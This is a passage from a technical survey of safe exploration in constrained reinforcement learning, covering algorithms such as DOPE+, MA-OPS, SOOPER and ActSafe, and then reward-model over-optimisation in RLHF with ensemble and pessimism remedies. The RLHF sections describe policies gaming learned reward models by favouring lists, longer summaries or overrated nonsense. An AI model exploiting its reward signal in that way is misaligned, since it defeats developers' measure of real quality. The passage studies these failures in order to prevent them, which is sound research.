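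Yu and colleagues improved the method again with DOPE+. DOPE sets its penalty as if every mistake about the next state could change the remaining cost by the maximum, H. That can't be true at every step, because the total cost of an episode is at most H. Yu and colleagues show that the variances of the remaining cost add up to at most about 2H² over an episode, whereas the cruder argument gives H³. This reduces the main multiplier in the penalty from 2H to 8√H.

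The new multiplier is smaller only when an episode has more than 16 steps, and DOPE+ adds more terms to the penalty. In a test with 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither broke the limit. Yu and colleagues found a small error in DOPE's proof, which assumes that the penalty never increases as data accumulate, and showed how to fix it.

The table gives the main term of each bound, without constants and logarithms.

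| Algorithm | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²·S·√(AK) | H²·S·√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³·S^1.5·√(AK) / slack | 0 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³·S^1.5·√(AK) / slack | a constant (net) |
| DOPE | H³·S·√(AK) / slack | 0 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·S·√(AK) / slack | 0 |

No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret better than H^1.5·√(SAK), even without a safety limit. When the slack is comparable to H, DOPE+ comes within a factor of √S of that bound, so the safety limit adds little to the regret. When the slack is small, the regret bounds are larger, because every bound with zero violations still divides by the slack.

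### Larger problems

All these algorithms keep a separate count for every state, which is impractical for problems with millions of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the counts with a linear model that describes each state and action using a fixed number of known features. Its algorithm has zero violations with high probability and regret proportional to √K/slack. Neither the regret bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states.

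Kitamura and colleagues first present the idea for a bandit problem, in which an episode is a single decision. The learner runs the fallback policy only when the uncertainty about that policy's safety exceeds half the slack, and the number of such rounds grows only with the logarithm of K. The bonuses are coupled here too, with the reward multiplier equal to the cost multiplier times (1 + 2B/slack), where B bounds the size of the unknown parameters. With B = 1 and a slack of 0.1, the reward bonus is 21 times the cost bonus.

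When the learner must also discover the features, the known guarantees are much weaker. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), regret and violation can both grow with K^(3/4)/slack. The algorithm also needs 2H + 1 runs per round, or 21 when H is 10. The bound leaves out the costs of the extra runs the algorithm uses to learn the features, even though those runs can do damage if they take place on a real machine.

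### How much of the price is unavoidable

Every algorithm with zero violations in the table above has a regret bound proportional to √K/slack. In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues said it was an open question whether the division by slack was necessary. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove that it is necessary when the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

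The argument compares a world where the best action's cost equals the limit with one where it exceeds the limit by an amount proportional to 1/√K. A learner can't reliably tell them apart within K episodes. In the second world, safety requires the learner to choose a lower-cost, less rewarding action with a probability proportional to 1/(slack·√K). The learner must therefore do the same in the first world, where it is unnecessary, and the lost reward adds up to √K/slack over K episodes. The argument doesn't seem to depend on rewards changing, so the same loss probably occurs when they are fixed.

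However, the slack in this lower bound is the largest that any policy could achieve, and the fallback policy's slack may be much smaller. Zuo and Stradi call the fallback's slack d and the largest one ρ. Earlier algorithms pay √K/d for the whole run. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with more slack and then uses it as the new fallback. Its regret is proportional to

√K/ρ + 1/(d·ρ).

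They also prove that no algorithm with zero violations can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the older bound is 100,000 and the new one is 11,000, ignoring constants.

MA-OPS calculates an optimistic estimate of slack, the largest that the data allow, and picks the policy that would achieve it. It then calculates a pessimistic lower bound on that policy's slack. If the lower bound is at least half the optimistic estimate, the search ends. If not, the learner needs more data about the policy, which may not be safe.

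The learner collects these data by mixing the candidate with the fallback policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the fallback policy costs 9, and the candidate may cost as much as 14. If the learner runs the fallback policy with probability 0.8 and the candidate with probability 0.2, the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, which satisfies the limit. But in one episode out of five, the learner runs a policy that may have an expected cost of 14, and under the theorem this counts as zero violations. That is reasonable if the limit is an average budget for energy or bandwidth, but not if a single episode at 14 could destroy the machine.

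## SOOPER: exploring with a cautious fallback policy

MA-OPS chooses between its candidate and the fallback policy before each episode, then follows that choice to the end even if costs accumulate. A robot could instead track the cost during the episode and switch to the fallback partway through. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) built the SOOPER algorithm on this idea in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The name stands for Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL (reinforcement learning). SOOPER is for machines whose positions, speeds and motor commands vary continuously, so it can't count visits to each state as OptPess-LP does.

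### The models and the fallback

The robot's next state is f(state, action) plus random noise, where f is unknown. The learner uses the data so far to calculate a best-guess prediction and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. The confidence set contains every model whose predictions stay within β·σ of the best guess, and it shrinks as the learner collects more data. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks on the same data and uses their disagreement as σ.

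The fallback policy comes from a simulator or from records of past operation. It must keep the expected cost within the budget under every model in the initial confidence set, which is built before the robot collects any data of its own. Later sets lie inside the initial one, so the fallback stays safe as long as the initial set contains the true model.

To get such a policy from a simulator, Wendl and colleagues vary physical properties such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They add a penalty to the cost wherever the varied simulators predict different outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid situations the simulator may model incorrectly.

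### The switching rule

Each step of a real episode works as follows.

1. The exploration policy proposes an action.
2. The learner makes a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the robot takes this action once and follows the fallback from then on.
3. It adds the cost already incurred.
4. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action and the process repeats. Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

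Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 6. If the pessimistic remaining cost is 3.5, the sum is 9.5 and the new action goes ahead. If it is 4.5, the sum is 10.5 and the fallback takes over. (This ignores discounting, which gives later costs less weight.)

The 4.5 includes the new action, while the fallback alone might need only 3.8. The test at the previous step already checked that switching now would keep the robot within the safety limit on average. The robot can therefore try actions that the fallback would never take, as long as it can still switch afterwards and stay within the limit.

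As with OptPess-LP, the guarantee covers only expected cost. If a skid leaves a car in a worse position than the model predicted, the fallback may add another 5 to the cost, bringing that run's total to 11.

Searching the whole confidence set for the worst model would take too much computation. SOOPER uses the best-guess model instead and adds λ·σ to the cost of every step. The proof requires

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β / (standard deviation of the noise),

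where C is at least the highest cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor and d is the number of state variables. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to the cost of a step that can't really cost more than 1. With a λ this large, the fallback would take over almost at once, so it is no surprise that the experiments treat λ as a setting to choose.

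### Planning in a world that ends

Between episodes, the learner trains its exploration policy in simulations of the best-guess model. A simulated crash does no damage, so the training has no safety limit. But a simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point.

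Suppose the fallback would earn 20. A reckless route appears to earn 80 but fails the switching test at the start, and a careful route earns 50 and passes at every step. If simulated runs never ended early, training would favour the reckless route, and the fallback would then take over every time on the real robot and earn 20. Ending a simulated run when the test fails makes the reckless route worth only 20 in simulation too, so the policy learns the careful one. If no safe route earned more than 20, the policy would have no reason to avoid the fallback.

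Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings in two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a simulated race car. Costs stayed high, and the learner did not reach the best safe performance. With the early endings kept, costs fell and the learner used the fallback less and less.

The optimism comes from a bonus proportional to σ, which the learner adds to the reward of every simulated step. The bonus draws the robot to poorly understood places, even where it expects little reward. Data from these places can show that more actions are safe, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate expansion stage like StageOpt's.

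### The two theorems

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes normally distributed noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the norm of f, the same kind of bound that SafeOpt needs. The true model must also lie in the confidence set, and the fallback must be safe under every initial model. This last assumption matters most, because the robot relies on the fallback whenever its own knowledge is insufficient. It is also hard to satisfy with a poor simulator, because the initial set of models is then wider and fewer policies are safe under all of them.

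The regret theorem bounds the total loss over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about f. This bound guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which is true for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones.

This theorem also assumes that, from every state, the fallback's true cost is no higher than the best policy's. Suppose the best policy has used 6 units of a cost budget of 10 and needs 3 more, but the fallback would need 5 from the same state. The switching rule will never let the robot reach that point, even with a perfect model, because 6 plus 5 exceeds the budget. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this case and show that SOOPER then converges to the best policy that always leaves enough budget for the fallback.

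The theorem also requires the fallback to choose its actions with some randomness. The proof uses data from the fallback's actions to bound the uncertainty about actions the robot was not allowed to take, so the fallback must have some chance of taking any action. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, the bound includes a factor of e^(2/s²), where s is the standard deviation of the fallback's choices. This factor is about 3,000 for s = 0.5 and about 10⁸⁷ for s = 0.1, so the theorem gives no useful bound on learning time when the fallback is nearly deterministic.

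### Simulated tasks and a real car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies under slightly wrong physics for five simulated tasks, which included walking and steering around obstacles. They then let SOOPER and three other algorithms continue learning under the correct physics, with five random seeds each. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget in every task. In tasks where other algorithms also stayed within it, SOOPER performed at least as well. The budget was checked against an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded it.

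The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre at higher speed counted more heavily against the safety limit. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. It also safely improved on a fallback trained from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

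Wendl and colleagues also varied the settings, mostly on the cart-pole task.

- **Pessimism (λ).** Higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, with only a small loss of reward. Lower values earned more.
- **Optimism (the size of the bonus).** Regret was lowest at a middle value. With a small bonus, the learner explored too little to enlarge the safe region, and with a large one it spent too many episodes exploring. The choice mattered less as training went on.
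- **Noise.** In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed safe when the researchers disturbed every command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although this noise breaks the theorem's assumptions.

These results are strong evidence that the switching rule works, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Nobody has shown that disagreement between neural networks bounds their error, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

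Many earlier methods in deep reinforcement learning also have a backup policy, often a simple one such as braking, though stopping isn't safe for every machine. Wendl and colleagues compared braking with a learned fallback on a navigation task. The learned fallback had been trained on a goal with twice the radius. Both kept the robot within the safety limit, but it learned faster with the learned fallback, which already steered it roughly toward the goal. When the exploration policy had to start from scratch, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

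### ActSafe: explore first, earn later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, separates exploration from reward maximisation in two stages, as StageOpt does. In the first stage, the learner ignores reward and runs the certified policy expected to pass through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it starts to maximise reward within the certified set.

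If ActSafe starts from one safe policy, then with high probability it stays within the safety limit in every episode, and it ends up close to the best policy it can safely reach. The theorem's bound on the number of episodes this takes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The theorem doesn't limit how badly the robot performs before then, whereas SOOPER's regret bound includes every episode.

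In tests with a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction broke it. ActSafe's final reward was lower, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For tasks with camera images, the learner got 200,000 steps of practice in which safety did not count, because a neural network with random weights can't identify danger. These steps made up less than 5% of the data, but on a real machine somebody would have to supervise them. SOOPER has a similar need and meets it by training the fallback policy before learning starts.

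The separate exploration stage is most useful when rewards are rare. In three navigation tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start, and broke the limit only once.

### Learning without resets

SOOPER and ActSafe reset the system for each episode, but a drone in flight can't return to its starting point every few seconds. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. Its safety limit is also stricter, because it applies at every moment rather than to a total. The drone follows a plan only if, under every plausible model, it stays within the limits and ends in a region known to be safe.

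Within those plans, the drone can be fully optimistic. It picks one plausible model and looks for a plan that would reach a poorly understood state if that model were true. If the drone gets there, it learns about that state. If it ends up elsewhere, the model was wrong about something along the way, and the drone learns from the error. Prajapat and colleagues therefore conclude that "no optimistic plan is bad".

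The proof bounds how far the drone can go off course. Suppose the model's error is at most 0.01 metres per step, there is no noise, and each step can multiply an existing error by up to 1.5. After five steps, the drone can be at most 0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴) ≈ 0.13 metres off course. If it is further off than that, the model's error must have exceeded 0.01 metres in at least one step.

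Over 20 steps, the same sum comes to 66 metres, so a deviation reveals almost nothing about small errors. For systems that magnify errors, the guarantees weaken exponentially as the plan gets longer.

After each update, the algorithm compares an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward with a pessimistic estimate of the reward it can already get safely. It stops exploring when the two are close, so it doesn't have to learn parts of the dynamics that don't matter for the task. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, its regret was about a tenth that of a two-stage method similar to ActSafe. Calculating a sequence of commands for the car took 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

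In return, Prajapat and colleagues need a firm bound on the noise and a safe region that is already well understood and where the drone can stay indefinitely. Their performance guarantee also covers only a limited planning horizon.

### Optimism about cost as well

ORAC, the algorithm in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses a lower bound on the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. This makes it cautious about bad luck but optimistic where its cost estimates are uncertain.

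A small maze shows why this can help. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always has a cost of 4. With a limit of 5 and a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path is acceptable on average, at 4.7, but not in the worst 5% of episodes, so the long path is the right choice. An existing risk-averse algorithm found it in 60% of training runs and otherwise got stuck, apparently because it overestimated the long path's cost and didn't explore it enough. ORAC found it in every run. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the existing algorithm succeeded in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%.

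In a harder task, where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the average cost over the worst half of runs was supposed to stay below 10. ORAC's final policy averaged 9.6 on this measure, and the existing algorithm averaged 11.9. When the researchers halved ORAC's optimism about cost, its average rose to 14.3. More optimism during training was therefore associated with a safer final policy, though results varied widely between seeds and the halved setting was tested on only four.

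ORAC does not ensure safety during learning, and its developers state that it aims only for a policy that is safe once deployed. That makes it suitable for a simulator, where the robot can learn which paths are unsafe without causing damage. A policy trained this way could become SOOPER's fallback, but only if it stayed within the safety limit under every plausible model of the real robot.

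## Reward-model ensembles: when the goal itself is a guess

The algorithms in the earlier sections learned from a reward they could observe, such as a drone's tracking score. No sensor measures the quality of a chatbot's reply, so developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which replies people would prefer. The objective is then a proxy for people's preferences, and optimism about it can do harm.

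### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps.

1. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
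3. Developers train the language model, which is the policy here, to write replies with high scores.

The third step usually maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model.

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the old model's. If the new model were twice as likely as the old one to give each reply it produces, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69. The best policy for this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the old model times e^(score/β), so a small β allows large changes.

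Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that doesn't change the language model. The model writes n replies, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In this section, a single score covers everything people want from a reply. Some developers also train a separate model of harm.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it misjudges some replies. Suppose one reply in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores at 6, while good replies score about 3. A batch of 10 replies has a 1% chance of containing such nonsense, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring reply, so it picks the nonsense whenever the batch contains it. As n grows, the true quality of the chosen reply rises at first, because the best ordinary reply improves, and then falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*,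 or reward hacking.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. A small language model wrote answers to each problem and a reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but had fallen to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If the reward model overrates a reply by one point, the best policy multiplies that reply's odds by an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward lost this way, which contains the same exponential of the reward model's error.

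Training also leads the policy towards replies that the reward model ranks less accurately. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model's preferences with those of a larger model that stood in for people. The two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when the replies resembled the reward model's training data, but on only 58.1% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of replies that did not resemble that data grew as the policy's training went on.

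Optimism makes this worse, because an optimist treats the nonsense reply's score of 6 ± 4 as 10. A gambler who overestimates a slot machine soon learns otherwise from its payouts. In standard RLHF, however, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the nonsense reply scores 6 every time and nothing corrects the error.

Designers therefore apply pessimism to the objective. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the tradeoff as fewer overestimates but more underestimates. A pessimistic system will pass over some excellent replies because they look unfamiliar.

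### Three rules for combining scores

A single reward model gives one score with no range around it. Developers can get a range by training several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Disagreement among the models' scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores into one.

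Suppose an ensemble has ten members, of which eight score a reply at 3 and two score it at −1.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (8 × 3 − 2 × 1)/10 | 2.2 |
| Worst case | lowest score | −1 |
| Mean minus λ × variance, with λ = 0.5 | 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.84 | 0.78 |

The variance is the sum of the squared deviations, 25.6, divided by 9. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members instead, which would give 0.92.

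If all ten members score a second, plain reply at 1, the mean rule chooses the disputed reply and the other two rules choose the plain one. If the plain reply scored only 0.5, the variance rule would switch to the disputed reply, but the worst-case rule would still reject it. The worst-case rule depends only on the lowest score, so one low score among a hundred members would have the same effect.

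The worst-case and variance rules work only if the members' scores have a common zero point. Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so a reward model that scores two replies at 3 and 1 makes the same predictions as one that scores them at 103 and 101. The lowest score in an ensemble of such models would be meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean rule does not need a common zero point, because adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt shifts every reply's mean equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

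### One formula with two signs

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that an optimist and a pessimist can use the same formula with opposite signs. They replace a reply's single score with a probability distribution p over possible scores, then ask which single number, the *effective reward*, should represent that distribution during training.

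The optimistic version averages over the possible scores. If the score were certain to be r, the best policy would multiply the reply's starting probability by e^(r/β). With an uncertain score, the average multiplier is E[e^(r/β)], where E means the average under p. The effective reward R is the certain score that would give the same multiplier, so e^(R/β) = E[e^(r/β)], and

R = β ln E[e^(r/β)].

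The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p),

where E_Q is the average under Q. The solution is Q(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β)/C, where C = E[e^(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this Q, ln(Q/p) = −r/β − ln C. The KL divergence is the average of that expression under Q, so the price is −E_Q[r] − β ln C. Adding the price to E_Q[r] cancels the reward terms and leaves

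R = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

Both results fit the formula R = ±β ln E[e^(±r/β)], with plus signs for the optimist and minus signs for the pessimist.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(tr)] = e^(μt + σ²t²/2). Putting in t = 1/β or t = −1/β gives

R = μ ± σ²/(2β).

With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and β = 0.5, the uncertainty raises the optimist's effective reward to 3 and lowers the pessimist's to 1.

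All three ensemble rules are special or limiting cases of the pessimistic formula. As β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p much, and the result approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can change p with almost no penalty, and the result approaches the worst case. For normally distributed scores, the formula is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The table applies the exact formula and the variance rule to the ten-member ensemble.

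| β | Exact pessimistic formula | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a score of −1 from 20% to 93%. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a result far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. The rule assumes a normal distribution, which has no lowest value, but this ensemble's scores fall into two clusters.

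The derivation doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's penalty for simplicity. This choice greatly affects λ. Coste and colleagues often set the policy's penalty at 0.01. Using the same value for the adversary would make λ equal to 50, but they used a λ of 0.1 in some of their reinforcement learning runs.

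Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for bad estimates of the variance. With five ensemble members, the typical relative error of these estimates is about 71%. The paper contains no experiments, so its recommended value of λ remains a hypothesis. Its account of what each rule assumes is more useful, because a developer can check whether an ensemble's scores look roughly normal.

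### The first ensemble experiments

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a true reward to compare with the proxy. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model (7 billion parameters) in place of people, a method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced. The model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

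With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles ended about 30% above the average single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% above it when they were noisy. Over-optimisation disappeared under the worst-case and variance rules but still occurred under the mean rule with noisy labels. One member that badly overrates a reply can pull up the mean, but the worst-case rule uses the lowest score, so a single accurate member is enough to prevent the error.

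In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this took a penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that performance suffered considerably.

The researchers also tracked disagreement within the ensemble. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores rose to about two and a half times its starting value under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance rule. As intended, the penalty kept the policy away from replies that the members disagreed about.

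Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They suspected that ensemble members are too similar if they all start from the same pretrained language model, so they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different replies, out of 16, more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run scored each other's top-ranked replies too highly.

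The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one taken from the language model without selection.

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members from different pretraining runs | 90% |

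Both ensembles in the table use the mean rule. In these experiments, the mean usually did at least as well as the pessimistic rules, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels. One likely reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues sampled at most 64 replies per prompt, which optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than sampling 12,500 does.

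### Errors that every member shares

If all ten members give a bad reply a score of 3, the mean and the lowest score are both 3 and the variance is zero, so all three rules give 3 for any value of λ.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in every task they studied, even with members from different pretraining runs. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of replies containing lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50%, even though lists were equally common among the replies people chose and the ones they rejected. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

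Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction in regions far from their training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those regions. SOOPER's uncertainty measure has the same weakness.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove an error that they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the performance of a policy trained on its mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models that the ensemble's training process could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. Suppose each member's error is a shared bias of 1 plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 members reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.1 but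 leaves the bias at 1.

Even the reassuring half of this theorem is weak in practice. The constant in its bound can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The theorem explains why ensembles can help and why shared errors persist, but a developer can't use it to decide how many members to train.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

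The KL penalty is itself a simple form of pessimism, since it discourages every departure from the starting model, but it doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. It can also fail to prevent over-optimisation. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single example of a poor reply in the data can mislead many preference-learning methods, even when the data cover the good replies well and the policy stays close to its starting point.

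In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed more selective methods. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model itself in rounds of three steps each.

1. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score.
2. Training lowers the score of that reply relative to a reference reply.
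3. A second term in the training objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons.

Lowering a score makes the reward model's predictions worse if the comparisons strongly support that score, but has little effect if the score was only a guess, so the method mostly lowers the guesses. It thus selects the least favourable reward model that still fits the data, which is close to the definition of pessimism over a confidence set.

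On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues could then run reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and the resulting policy performed well even though it had moved far from the data. Their theoretical guarantee is narrower because it compares the method only with policies whose replies the data cover. They also warn that too much pessimism would exclude good policies.

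Dai and colleagues penalise only unfamiliar replies. Their reward model also learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in its own training data. If the policy chooses a continuation that those data don't support, the algorithm gives that choice the lowest possible value. Supported choices keep their normal value, so they act rather like a certified set within which the policy is free to seek the highest score. Being in this set means that the reward model can judge a reply, but not that the reply is safe.

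In tests with reward models of three sizes, this method kept increasing the true reward, while ensembles of four members still over-optimised. It also worked at larger KL divergences than an ordinary KL penalty did. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the true reward came from a larger reward model. The method assumes that the reward model is right about familiar replies, so it would not remove a preference for long summaries learned from the data.

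Yu and colleagues turned a tool for optimistic exploration into one for pessimism. In some game-playing systems, a small network learns to predict the output of another network. Its predictions are poor in situations it has rarely seen, so designers add the prediction error to the reward as a bonus for curiosity. Yu and colleagues subtract it:

pessimistic score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

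They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using only ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per problem.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Both combined | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

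The combined score was best on the problems the small network had trained on. On the other two sets, it was better to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer. This supports pessimism, but it also shows how bad this reward model was on unfamiliar problems, and pessimism would have less room to improve on a better one. The choice of features also matters. When the small network instead predicted the output of a random network, as the curiosity method usually does, accuracy on school mathematics never exceeded 75% with 512 answers.

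### When fresh labels make optimism useful again

All these methods work with a fixed set of comparisons. If people keep labelling new replies during training, an overrated reply gets a poor label and its score falls. Optimism is then useful for the same reason as in the slot machine problem, because trying an uncertain reply shows whether it is good.

Collecting new labels isn't enough. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the current policy writes two replies, someone labels them and training continues on the enlarged dataset. If the starting model almost never gives the best reply, the policy may never produce it, so nobody can label it.

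Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen even with only two possible replies. For some starting models, the policy has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

Their own algorithm, XPO, makes two changes to each round.

1. The current policy writes one reply, and the starting model writes the other.
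2. After the labelling, training adds a term that lowers the probability of the starting model's replies. A parameter α sets its strength.

The added term is a form of optimism, although it contains no reward estimate. For the best policy, every reply satisfies

best achievable value = reward − β ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability).

If the policy gives a familiar reply a lower probability while that reply's reward stays the same, the right-hand side rises. The policy therefore behaves as if better replies exist elsewhere. It either finds them or gets labels showing that the unfamiliar replies were no better.

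With this change, the number of labels needed no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. The error bound still contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. When R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. It arises because the reward is learned from comparisons. People would prefer a reply with a five-point lead 99.3% of the time and one with a six-point lead 99.8% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two leads apart.

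*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) takes up this problem. It also summarizes the optimistic methods of 2024 as choosing the reward model that fits the comparisons well and gives the best policy the *highest* reward. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic method chooses one that also fits the comparisons well but gives the selected replies the *lowest* score relative to a reference. The two objectives are nearly the same except for a sign, much like the two effective rewards. The optimistic rule suits training with a steady supply of new labels, while the pessimistic one suits a fixed dataset.

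The experimental case for optimism is weaker than the theoretical one. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds and compared XPO with the same procedure without the optimistic term. XPO scored 29.4 against 27.3 on one chat benchmark and 27.2 against 24.9 on another. They caution that results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so the gains may be due to chance.

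The labels in this experiment also came from a fixed preference model, not from people. If that model overrates long replies, an optimistic policy that tries one will get a favourable label, and the new data will reinforce the error.

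## Language models trained with a separate harm limit

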